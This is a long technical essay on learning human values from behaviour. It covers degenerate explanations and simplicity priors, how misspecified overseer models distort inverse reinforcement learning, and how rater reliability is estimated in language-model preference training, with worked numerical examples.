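Suppose the agent acts for ten steps, and in the original world the best policy earns 9 and the worst earns 1. A policy's total in the mirror image is 10 minus its total in the original, so the best and worst totals there are also 9 and 1. An agent that earns 7 in the original earns 3 in the mirror image. Its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy, is 2 in the original and 6 in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to 8 for every policy, so at least one of them must be 4 or more, which is at least half of the largest possible regret, 8.

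In general, a policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the unknown planner corresponds to the corruption. The bound limits what a system can guarantee, but it doesn't mean the system will do badly, since the mirror-image values may be very unlikely. Calling them unlikely requires a prior, though, and the obvious candidate is a preference for simple explanations.

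### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The degenerate explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

If a planner and reward function fit a person, running the planner on the reward function produces that person's policy. Adding one short instruction to a program for the pair therefore turns it into a program for the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. All the degenerate explanations come close to this minimum length because they add very little to the policy. The indifferent planner adds an instruction to ignore the reward and follow the policy. The maximiser adds a reward of 1 for following the policy and an instruction to pick the highest score.

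A similar trick reverses any explanation of behaviour. If we flip the sign of the reward function and have the planner flip it back, the behaviour stays the same. Under the reversed explanation, the rater values wrong answers but reliably acts against that value on arithmetic. The two flips take little code, so this explanation is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as flipping a sign or picking the highest score take little code. The choice of language matters because someone could design one in which the single character "0" stands for the ordinary explanation and every other explanation takes a very long program. Choosing the simplest explanation would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it in. Program lengths in two languages differ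 by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the claim that ordinary languages qualify is semi-formal.

The other half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons. First, a full account of human bias would have to include the size of every effect like one found in an experiment, where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, they argue that what counts as irrational depends on who is judging, so settling on one account adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, people have looked for a simple theory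 of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

These reasons show that the ordinary explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than it needs to be to produce human behaviour, which is itself complicated. The shortest program that generates this behaviour might work by representing a person's values and biases. The ordinary explanation would then be the simplest, and the degenerate ones slightly longer. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The proofs treat such differences as negligible, so they don't rule this possibility out.

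The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour would separate their values from their mistakes only with a lot of luck. It would have to divide into a part that an AI system should serve and a part that it should correct, and nothing about short programs makes that likely.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent explanation remains close to the simplest even if the measure counts running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would probably allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a person is indifferent in half of all situations and a perfect maximiser in the rest.

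### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to a system that knows only what a person does and considers every possible planner. It does not cover information about how the person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand.

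If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter, because one version calculates the odds from the cards and the other estimates them from Bob's manner. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If Alice were human, someone would have to work out what the signals in her brain represent.

One could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with a winning hand and folds with a losing one, most people would conclude that she wants the money. To conclude this, they must assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows, which is a restriction on her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a normative assumption. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

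### What each way out assumes

Shah and colleagues' first algorithm starts with tasks on which the designers already know the person's reward function. If the designers know that the rater wants correct arithmetic, they can rule out the perfect minimiser, who would have picked the wrong answer. The designers' claim to know this is a normative assumption, because it requires deciding that the rater values correct answers and that a wrong pick on these tasks is a mistake.

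The arithmetic tasks help a system interpret the rater's choices on tax law only if the rater plans the same way on both. Shah and colleagues also make this assumption. It doesn't by itself settle the sign of the reward, because the shared planner could be one that reverses the reward on every task. It also affects how the system interprets a rater who picks the correct answer in arithmetic but the confident answer in tax law. If the shared planner cannot represent a rater's inability to check an answer, the system has to conclude that the rater wants different things from arithmetic and tax advice.

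Their second algorithm assumes instead that people are close to optimal, meaning that they mostly do what serves their values. This rules out the minimiser and the rater who wants wrong answers but keeps failing to choose them. It doesn't rule out the maximiser, who is exactly optimal. If everyone is assumed to be exactly optimal, every mistake is interpreted as something the person wanted. Designers therefore have to decide how far from optimal a person may be, which amounts to deciding how much of the behaviour to treat as mistaken.

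Another option is to use people's judgements of one another. People constantly infer each other's values and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A system could try to learn these assumptions from remarks such as "the confident tone fooled them".

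This requires the system to take such remarks at face value. If it treated them as more behaviour from people with unknown planners, it would face the original problem again. Someone must also choose whose judgements to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

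### When the rules supply the reward

Sometimes the reward is known largely independently of any theory of human error. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, researchers can use the server's choices to infer the server's beliefs instead of the reward.

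Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, applied this idea to elite players choosing whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. From the results of past points, they estimated how likely each kind of serve was to succeed in each situation. They then used three planners to infer what the servers seemed to believe about those odds. The first planner maximises the chance of winning the whole game, the second the current point, and the third the point on the current serve.

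The inferred beliefs depended on which planner was assumed. If players were planning for the whole game, their choices implied beliefs much too pessimistic compared with the record. If they were thinking only about the current serve, they wouldn't vary their first and second serves as they do. The planner that looks ahead to the end of the point fitted best in most cases, and under it the players' choices were close to the best response to what they seemed to believe.

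Anderson and colleagues therefore blame poor serving mainly on false beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than an inability to plan. They estimate that the best choice of serves would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt, though he eventually would. Such estimates also tend to be too high because the real odds are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of plausible odds, strategies based on those odds still won significantly more often than the players' own.

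Even here the reward is an assumption about what players want. A player who was conserving energy, or saving a favourite serve for a more important game, would appear to hold false beliefs. That risk is small in tennis, because most players are trying to win most of the time. But raters who compare a language model's answers have no equivalent of a score, and it isn't always clear what they are supposed to be judging.

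### What counts as a rater's mistake

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely explain what role raters' judgements are meant to play, and distinguishes three possible roles: *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*. Each implies a different idea of error. If seven of ten raters judge a joke offensive, whether the other three are mistaken may depend on which role their judgements were meant to play.

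If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a rater is wrong whenever the designers would have disagreed. If the designers find the joke harmless, seven of the ten raters made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT project in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and when hiring they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

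Raters may instead provide evidence about something independent of the designers. When they disagree about a factual question, such as whether a medical claim is true, at least one of them is wrong, and the majority is often the better guess. But if the question is what the community finds offensive and seven of ten raters say a comment offends them, the 70% is the finding, and all ten may have reported their own reactions accurately.

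On the authority model, the raters decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature. The three who didn't mind the joke were outvoted but not mistaken, because no right answer exists apart from the vote. Coyne adds that the raters must be a random or representative group, the designers must agree to be bound by their decisions, and each judgement must still be a reasonable view of what "offensive" means.

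A system that estimates reliability from agreement therefore makes a normative assumption. Coyne considers agreement a suitable check when raters extend the designers' judgement or report on facts, but not when they represent the range of opinion or exercise authority. In the latter cases, giving the three dissenters a low β would discard part of what the designers wanted to learn, or take away votes the dissenters were entitled to.

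Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. Coyne suggests that instructions like these may partly explain why raters often disagree. The paper mainly recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For example, developers might check ratings of factual accuracy against expert answers, but have a representative panel rate offensiveness and preserve any disagreements among its members.

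## How far an assumed model can be wrong before it misleads

Every overseer model is wrong to some degree, so designers need to know how much an error in the model can distort the inference about what the overseer wants. Two mathematical analyses have produced very different results. Skalse and Abate find that a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan find that, under certain conditions, the inferred values become steadily more accurate as the model improves.

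### The errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate imagine a system that has observed an overseer for long enough to determine the probability of every action in every situation. The system searches for a reward function that would produce exactly this behaviour if its model of the overseer were right. If the model is wrong, the reward function the system finds may differ from the true one. A model is *robust* to a given error if this difference does not matter, whatever the true reward function is.

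The analysis uses two standards to judge whether the inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. The looser standard requires the two functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for the three usual models. The third, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises reward plus a weighted bonus for acting unpredictably.

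| Assumed model | Best policies stay right if the overseer really … | Full order stays right if the overseer really … |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | fits the model exactly | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | follows the Boltzmann formula with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple condition) | fits the model with any weight |

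The Boltzmann model can be far more wrong than the assumption of optimality before it misleads. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and an overseer picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. This departs from the Boltzmann model because the overseer picks the worst answer as often as the middling one. A system that assumes β = 1 infers that the best answer is worth ln(60/20), or about 1.10, more than each of the others. It identifies the best answer correctly but rates the other two equally, so it would have no reason to prefer the middling answer if the best one became unavailable.

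The Boltzmann model tolerates almost any kind of noise, but it fails exactly when a bias makes a worse option the overseer's most common choice, as with the rater who picks confident wrong answers about tax law.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, or to wrong assumptions about what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate found the result on discounting surprising, because researchers usually choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out afterwards which rate a person used. They supposed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct order of policies, but they couldn't check this because their test could only show whether two reward functions were equivalent.

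### Measuring the distance between reward functions

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong an assumed model can be before it misleads, which requires a measure of how different two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because the size of the change in rewards doesn't show whether decisions change. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves every decision the same. If two options have rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, swapping those rewards reverses the decision even though the numbers hardly change.

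Their measure, called a STARC distance, has three steps:

1. Remove everything that can't affect the order of policies. This includes potential shaping, and any transfer of reward between the possible outcomes of one action that leaves the action's average reward the same.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

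With the three answers, step 1 only subtracts the average. This turns the true values (0, 1, 2) into (−1, 0, 1), and scaling to length 1 gives (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The same steps turn the inferred values (0, 0, 1.10) into (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Half the distance between the two scaled vectors is about 0.26.

A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function under which every policy is equally good is 0.5 away from any other. Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the approximate distance between two unrelated (orthogonal) reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71. The measure is useful because a small distance guarantees that pursuing the inferred reward can lose only a small share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some change of policy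 that looks like an improvement under the inferred reward loses a large share of that gap.

They use this measure to prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward can tolerate all small errors in its predictions. However small the error, there is some overseer whose values are almost the opposite of those the system infers.

The proof relies on overseers who are nearly indifferent. At β = 1, someone who values A over B by 0.02 picks A 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit of picking the second option lowers this to 49.5%, the system concludes that B is better. This overseer would barely mind the mistake, but the same 50.5% also fits an overseer with β = 0.01 who values A over B by 2 and would mind a lot. Designers can't avoid the problem by ruling out reward functions with very small numbers, because potential shaping can make the numbers arbitrarily large without changing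 the behaviour.

### A small error in the discount rate

The result on discounting holds even when the overseer isn't indifferent. Skalse and Abate explain it with a person who can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the destination is home and the stop is a shop. Going straight home is worth 0, the walk to the shop is worth −8, and arriving home with the shopping is worth 10. The person multiplies each later reward by 0.9, so the detour is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. At β = 1, the person stops at the shop 73% of the time.

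A system that assumes a discount of 0.95 also works out from the 73% that the detour is worth 1. It therefore looks for a value a for the walk and a value b for the arrival that satisfy a + 0.95b = 1. One solution is a = 1 and b = 0. Another is a = −94 and b = 100. At the person's real discount of 0.9, this second solution makes the detour worth −94 + 90 = −4, so going straight home looks better. A closer guess doesn't rule out such reversals. With an assumed discount of 0.901, a = −4,504 and b = 5,000 fit the behaviour, and at the real discount they again make the detour worth −4.

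Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is off by any amount, the inferred reward function isn't guaranteed to be closer to the truth than one that values everything equally. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

This error is often less serious in practice than it sounds. If the system keeps using 0.95 on the same walk, it will still choose the detour, because it fitted its numbers at 0.95. The error matters when someone uses those numbers with a different discount, or when the overseer's impatience was a mistake. Suppose the walk is really worth −9.2, and on reflection the overseer would want to discount by 0.95. The detour is then worth 0.3 at that discount but −0.2 at the one they act on, so they usually skip it. A system that assumes 0.95 will infer that they don't want the shopping enough to justify the detour.

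Wrong assumptions about what actions do cause the same problem. In another of their examples, an agent that tries to move right on a slippery grid is equally likely to end up directly right, above right or below right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs for moves to the left, they are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. Without slipping, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

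People also seem to discount hyperbolically, so no single exponential rate is right for them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that even with the right discount function, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct best policy for such a person. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. From home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

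Different values fit this behaviour just as well. Suppose the person likes buying memberships (worth 1), finds exercise slightly unpleasant (−1) and gets nothing from it afterwards. Buying is again worth 1 and exercising −1. Even an assistant that knows the person's discounting perfectly can't tell from these choices whether to encourage them to exercise.

### When a better model gives a better reward

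Hong and colleagues describe the unknown reward with a few numbers, such as the value of reaching a goal. Their program picks the numbers that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the overseer's real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the real probability of each action divided by the predicted one. If the overseer picks the better of two options 80% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is

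0.8 × ln(0.80/0.73) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.27) ≈ 0.013

and a perfect model would score 0.

For any task with a continuous range of actions, any overseer model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues prove that there is an overseer whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They put the squared error at more than half the largest possible. Their proof supports only about a quarter of the largest possible in general, since if the reward is a number from 0 to 1 and the program infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25.

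The proof builds an overseer who matches the model everywhere except in tiny regions around the recorded actions. In the paper's example, an overseer picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. The only recorded choice is 1, so the program infers that high numbers are better. The overseer actually prefers low numbers, but has a billionfold bias towards numbers almost exactly equal to 1.

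This overseer stays close to the model only if the region is extremely narrow. If the region is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, fewer than one choice in a million falls inside it, so a real record would almost never contain such a choice. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their good news is a limit on the average error:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

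The divergence covers only the situations the overseer encounters, and only the true reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit. Under a wrong model, a wrong reward can explain the data better than the true one, but the KL divergence limits how much better. The number c then converts this small advantage in fit into a small distance between the two rewards.

The conversion requires *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount c, so the curve can have only one peak and no flat stretches. In the example with 80% and 73%, if the true gap is 1 and the designers know that it lies between −2 and 2, then c is about 0.105 and the limit on the squared error is about 0.25. The program infers a gap of 1.39, which is a squared error of 0.15.

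If the designers allow gaps of up to 10, the limit becomes useless. Choices with such large gaps are almost certain, so the curve is nearly flat there, and the limit exceeds the largest error that could occur.

Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. But they found a counterexample on a three-by-three grid. From the centre, going up is best when the reward parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. This would happen if going up led to a choice between prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, while another direction led to a prize worth 6. Seeing the person go up then supports θ = 1 and θ = 9 equally, so the curve has two peaks.

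Potential shaping also breaks the condition, because it changes the reward without changing behaviour. The curve is then flat in that direction, so c is zero and there is no limit on the error. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined.

### Tests on grids and a moon lander

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong overseer model on three grids. Each grid had a goal worth 3 beyond some lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. One kind of simulated overseer underestimated this risk, and another gave too little weight to the future. The program modeled the overseer as noisy but unbiased and inferred the goal's value within a given range of 1 to 4. The error in that value grew at most in proportion to the KL divergence between the modeled and simulated overseers, and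 small divergences led to small errors.

This is much better than their theory guarantees for a wrong discount rate. On these grids, with five actions and a true discount of 0.98, their formula allows a KL divergence of up to 900 when the overseer discounts by 0.95. For comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to all five actions has a divergence of only about 1.6 from an overseer who always takes the same one.

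The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engine would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

For a test with human data, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a network to imitate the players. This network served as the overseer whose behaviour the program had to explain. They then made the program's model of the overseer more accurate in steps, by mixing more of the network's behaviour into a near-optimal player. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved at each step.

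This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. Researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which moved it straight towards the truth, and a model that designers improve in practice won't move so directly. The program also had to find only one number in all these tests.

### Why the conclusions differ

In the example of the walk past the shop, the effect of assuming the wrong discount depends on what the system already knows. Suppose it knows that the walk to the shop is worth −8 and has to infer only the value of arriving home with the shopping. With the wrong discount of 0.95, it solves −8 + 0.95b = 1 and gets 9.47 instead of 10. The error shrinks as the assumed discount approaches the true one, as Hong and colleagues would predict. The reversals that Skalse and Abate describe appear only when both values are unknown and the system can adjust one to compensate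 for the other.

Hong and colleagues rule out such trades by assuming that the correct model would identify a single reward function from the data. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases. In their own theorems, the system may consider every possible reward function. They accept that a smaller set of reward functions could remove some of the worst cases, but note that the designers would have to be sure it still contained the true one.

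The groups also want different kinds of guarantee. Skalse and Abate count a model as a failure if it leads to even one badly misread reward function, including one an overseer would almost never have. Hong and colleagues average over the data an overseer is likely to produce. But averaging doesn't guarantee good results. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming that biased people were Boltzmann-rational did much more damage than any difference between the biases. Those biases were often large, so this result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' limit.

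Neither group can guarantee that the inferred reward will work in a new environment. Hong and colleagues compare the reward values directly because some environments could magnify even a small error in them. Skalse and Abate show that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment isn't guaranteed to produce the right policy under new dynamics, even if the overseer model is perfect.

Watching the overseer in several environments helps. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses where to watch next. It tries each available environment in turn, then asks for demonstrations where they would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. In the paper's experiments, the system needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

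Hong and colleagues' result is the better guide when designers have good reason to think only a few numbers are unknown, such as where a pilot wants to land. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more when a system has to learn a whole set of values from scratch and then act on them in new situations.

### Why a wrong β is sometimes harmless

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model ranks policies correctly whatever β the designers assume. But Ghosal and colleagues found in experiments that overestimating β did real damage. Both findings are correct, because a system can make up for a wrong β only if it can rescale the rewards.

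The program that assumed β = 10 inferred indifference from nine right answers out of ten because it compared only two gaps, 0 and 1. If it could have used any gap, it would have arrived at ln(9)/10, or about 0.22, which fits the answers perfectly and puts the options in the right order. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, all the candidate reward functions had the same length, so the program couldn't shrink the rewards to compensate for a β that was too high.

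More data doesn't solve this. If the overseer got 900 out of 1,000 comparisons right, the program with two candidate gaps would assign an even higher probability to the overseer being indifferent. If the prior instead makes some sizes of reward unlikely but doesn't exclude any, the wrong β distorts conclusions drawn from a few answers, but enough data overcomes the prior.

The theorem also assumes that one β applies to every kind of feedback, and it covers only how policies are ranked. Villin and colleagues analyse a case in which the scale of the rewards also matters. They judge a system by its reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, so inflated rewards make it behave too predictably. For small errors in β, doubling the error can quadruple the loss, and more demonstrations never remove that loss.

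Even the correct β isn't always the best one to assume for a particular set of rewards. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models overseers who also choose what kind of feedback to give, with a separate β for how well they make that choice. In a simulation with 50 random reward functions, assuming the true value of this β did not always give the lowest regret.

### Options the overseer never had

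The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options, so the designers also have to specify what the options were. These are known when a rater compares two options, but with a demonstration the system has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

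Suppose the robot assumes β = 1 and starts with equal odds on "the cheap packet is better by 2" and "the flashy packet is better by 2". Seeing the person buy the flashy packet shifts the odds to about 7 to 1 in its favour. The odds should not have changed, because someone who sees only one packet will buy it whatever they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who picked the best path they knew of across grids with lava and a goal. The robot assumed that people knew of too few paths, too many, or a partly different set, with 24 cases of each kind. The median loss was zero for all three kinds, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did.

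The average losses varied a lot, and one kind of mistake was much worse than the others. It occurred when only the robot had considered the best path and the person also had options that the robot had left out. The worst loss from this mistake was about ten times the worst in the neighbouring categories. In the extreme case, the person chooses the worst of the options the robot considers, and the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

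A small error in the assumed model can be enough to mislead a robot. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot's model also included paths that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. When the person took a long route through lava to reach the goal, the robot misjudged how they felt about lava and got 0.666 less reward than a robot that knew which paths the person had considered.

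Freedman and colleagues also prove that when mistakes don't affect the person's choice, the gains and losses cancel out exactly if the robot is as likely to credit the person with too many options as with too few. This is because swapping the real and the assumed options turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one. But designers probably don't err evenly, because it is easier to imagine options that a person overlooked than to forget ones that they considered.

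Crediting people with too many options is also riskier in the worst case. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves that a robot that overestimates what a person can do may learn the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it may learn nothing. The results differ from Freedman and colleagues' even balance because, in their balanced case, the person could still choose the best option. The serious harm occurs when the robot assumes the person could have done something better than they were able to, and takes their failure to do it as a sign that they didn't want it. A language model trained on human-written answers would have the same problem if its designers assumed that the writers could have produced any text. It would treat every error the writers couldn't avoid as something they preferred.

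### Learned models are wrong too

A learned overseer model may be more accurate than a written one, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that it will never be completely accurate. Their theorems depend only on how the model differs from the person, so they apply whether a designer wrote the model or a network learned it. A neural network's predictions usually vary smoothly with the reward, so a learned model is vulnerable to the same reversals when overseers are nearly indifferent. If the network has learned to plan ahead, it also contains something like a discount rate that is hard to read off.

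Hong and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because training a network to predict people's choices directly reduces its KL divergence from their behaviour. But calibration tasks reduce the divergence only for the rewards they use, and the limit on the error depends on the divergence at the overseer's true reward, which the system is trying to learn. Good predictions alone are a poor guide to that reward, as Shah and colleagues found when they trained a planner and a reward function together without a near-optimal starting point.

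Skalse and Abate recommend that designers examine an inferred reward function carefully before relying on it, and that they combine behaviour with other evidence of what the person wants. They also suggest training methods that allow for errors in the reward function.

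## Whether rater reliability can be estimated in language-model training

Most reward models still use the same β for every rater and every comparison. Researchers have tried estimating β at three levels instead. Some estimate it for each rater, treating reliability as a trait of the person. Others estimate it for each comparison, assuming that everyone is less reliable on some comparisons than on others. Others estimate it for each judgement, so that it also depends on which answer the rater picked and two people can get different values on the same comparison.

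The ratios between raters' βs can be estimated from their choices alone only if the raters share the same values. Without that assumption, a method needs another standard for correct judgement. Existing methods use agreement among raters, each rater's consistency when asked the same question again, another AI model's verdict, or known answers.

### A reliability score for each rater

Giving each rater their own β is a common way to handle differences between raters, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. They consider one number per person restrictive, because the same rater may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. Some newer methods therefore let β vary with the type of prompt or estimate it from the rater's background.

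*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested a per-rater method on two public datasets of human comparisons. The method gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a β. For each possible true verdict (A is better, B is better, or a tie), the table gives the probability that this rater answers A, B or tie. The table can represent habits that β can't, such as calling nearly everything a tie to avoid committing. But unlike the Boltzmann model, the method assumes that a rater is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one.

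Nobody knows the true verdicts, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between two steps, following a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Use the raters' tables to calculate how likely each verdict is for every comparison.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each rater's table.

Suppose, leaving ties aside, that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first picks A and the others pick B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds on A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. The method therefore favors A despite the majority, and its next step counts the first rater's answer as 0.8 correct and each of the others as 0.2 correct. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates in the same way while training the language model, and gives suspect labels less weight.

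Once the values in the tables stop changing, a rater's reliability score is the average of their chances of getting each of the three verdicts right. Someone who answered without reading would score one third. The method discards every comparison it labels a tie and trains on the rest, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. The weights differ only modestly because the formula never goes below one half. At the simplest setting, a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

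The first dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, some of them domain experts. The raters' average score was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues traced these low scores mainly to raters who had labelled very few comparisons. The lowest scores therefore reflect a lack of data more than bad judgement, so a developer who used them to dismiss raters would often dismiss the wrong ones.

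Huang and colleagues then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by three standard methods, with and without the reliability scores. They measured how often the models' answers beat those of older GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks. With DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, the reliability scores raised the Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across both datasets, 32 of 36 results improved, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 came from one method, SimPO.

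The improvement may have come from dropping contested comparisons rather than from knowing who was reliable. A simple vote would have produced ties on 12% of the MultiPref comparisons, but the new method classified 29% as ties and left them out of training. Dropping the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence achieved about half of the gain on Arena-Hard, although it slightly lowered one of the other scores. The paper doesn't include a more telling test, which would give every rater the same table of error rates and drop the same number of contested pairs.

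The second dataset, HelpSteer2, raises the same doubt because it has no rater identities. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute, so "rater 3" is whoever gave the third rating on each pair. The six positions received scores from 0.479 to 0.699 and differed in how generously and how decisively they rated. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in rating behaviour. But no score describes a particular person, and the scores may not measure care. If a project collected extra ratings only when the first few disagreed, for example, the later positions would score badly because their pairs were harder.

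The method still helped on HelpSteer2, where it produced the largest gain in the study. The Llama model trained with SimPO rose from 6.1% to 26.1% on Arena-Hard, although the same model scored 36.9% before any of this training. If the method works this well without rater identities, much of its benefit probably comes from identifying contested comparisons.

Leaving out difficulty may also distort the scores. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), statistical tests rejected Dawid and Skene's model but did not reject a version that allows for differences between items. When Huang and colleagues' method puts the odds on a pair at 50:50, either answer earns only half a credit, so someone with many such pairs ends up with a lower score, although Huang and colleagues say their scores don't penalise people who happen to get ambiguous pairs.

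### Whether reliability belongs to the rater

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that reliability is not a stable trait, which would make a single score for each rater less useful. They studied PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. On three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words, raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

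To find out where inconsistency comes from, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as across prompts in general.

They then fitted a statistical model to 2,216 of these ratios from 97 raters. Age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation. Of the remaining variance, differences between themes accounted for 0.036 (51%), differences between raters for 0.008 (about 11%), and everything else for 0.026. These figures suggest that a single β per person would miss most of what makes a judgement unreliable.

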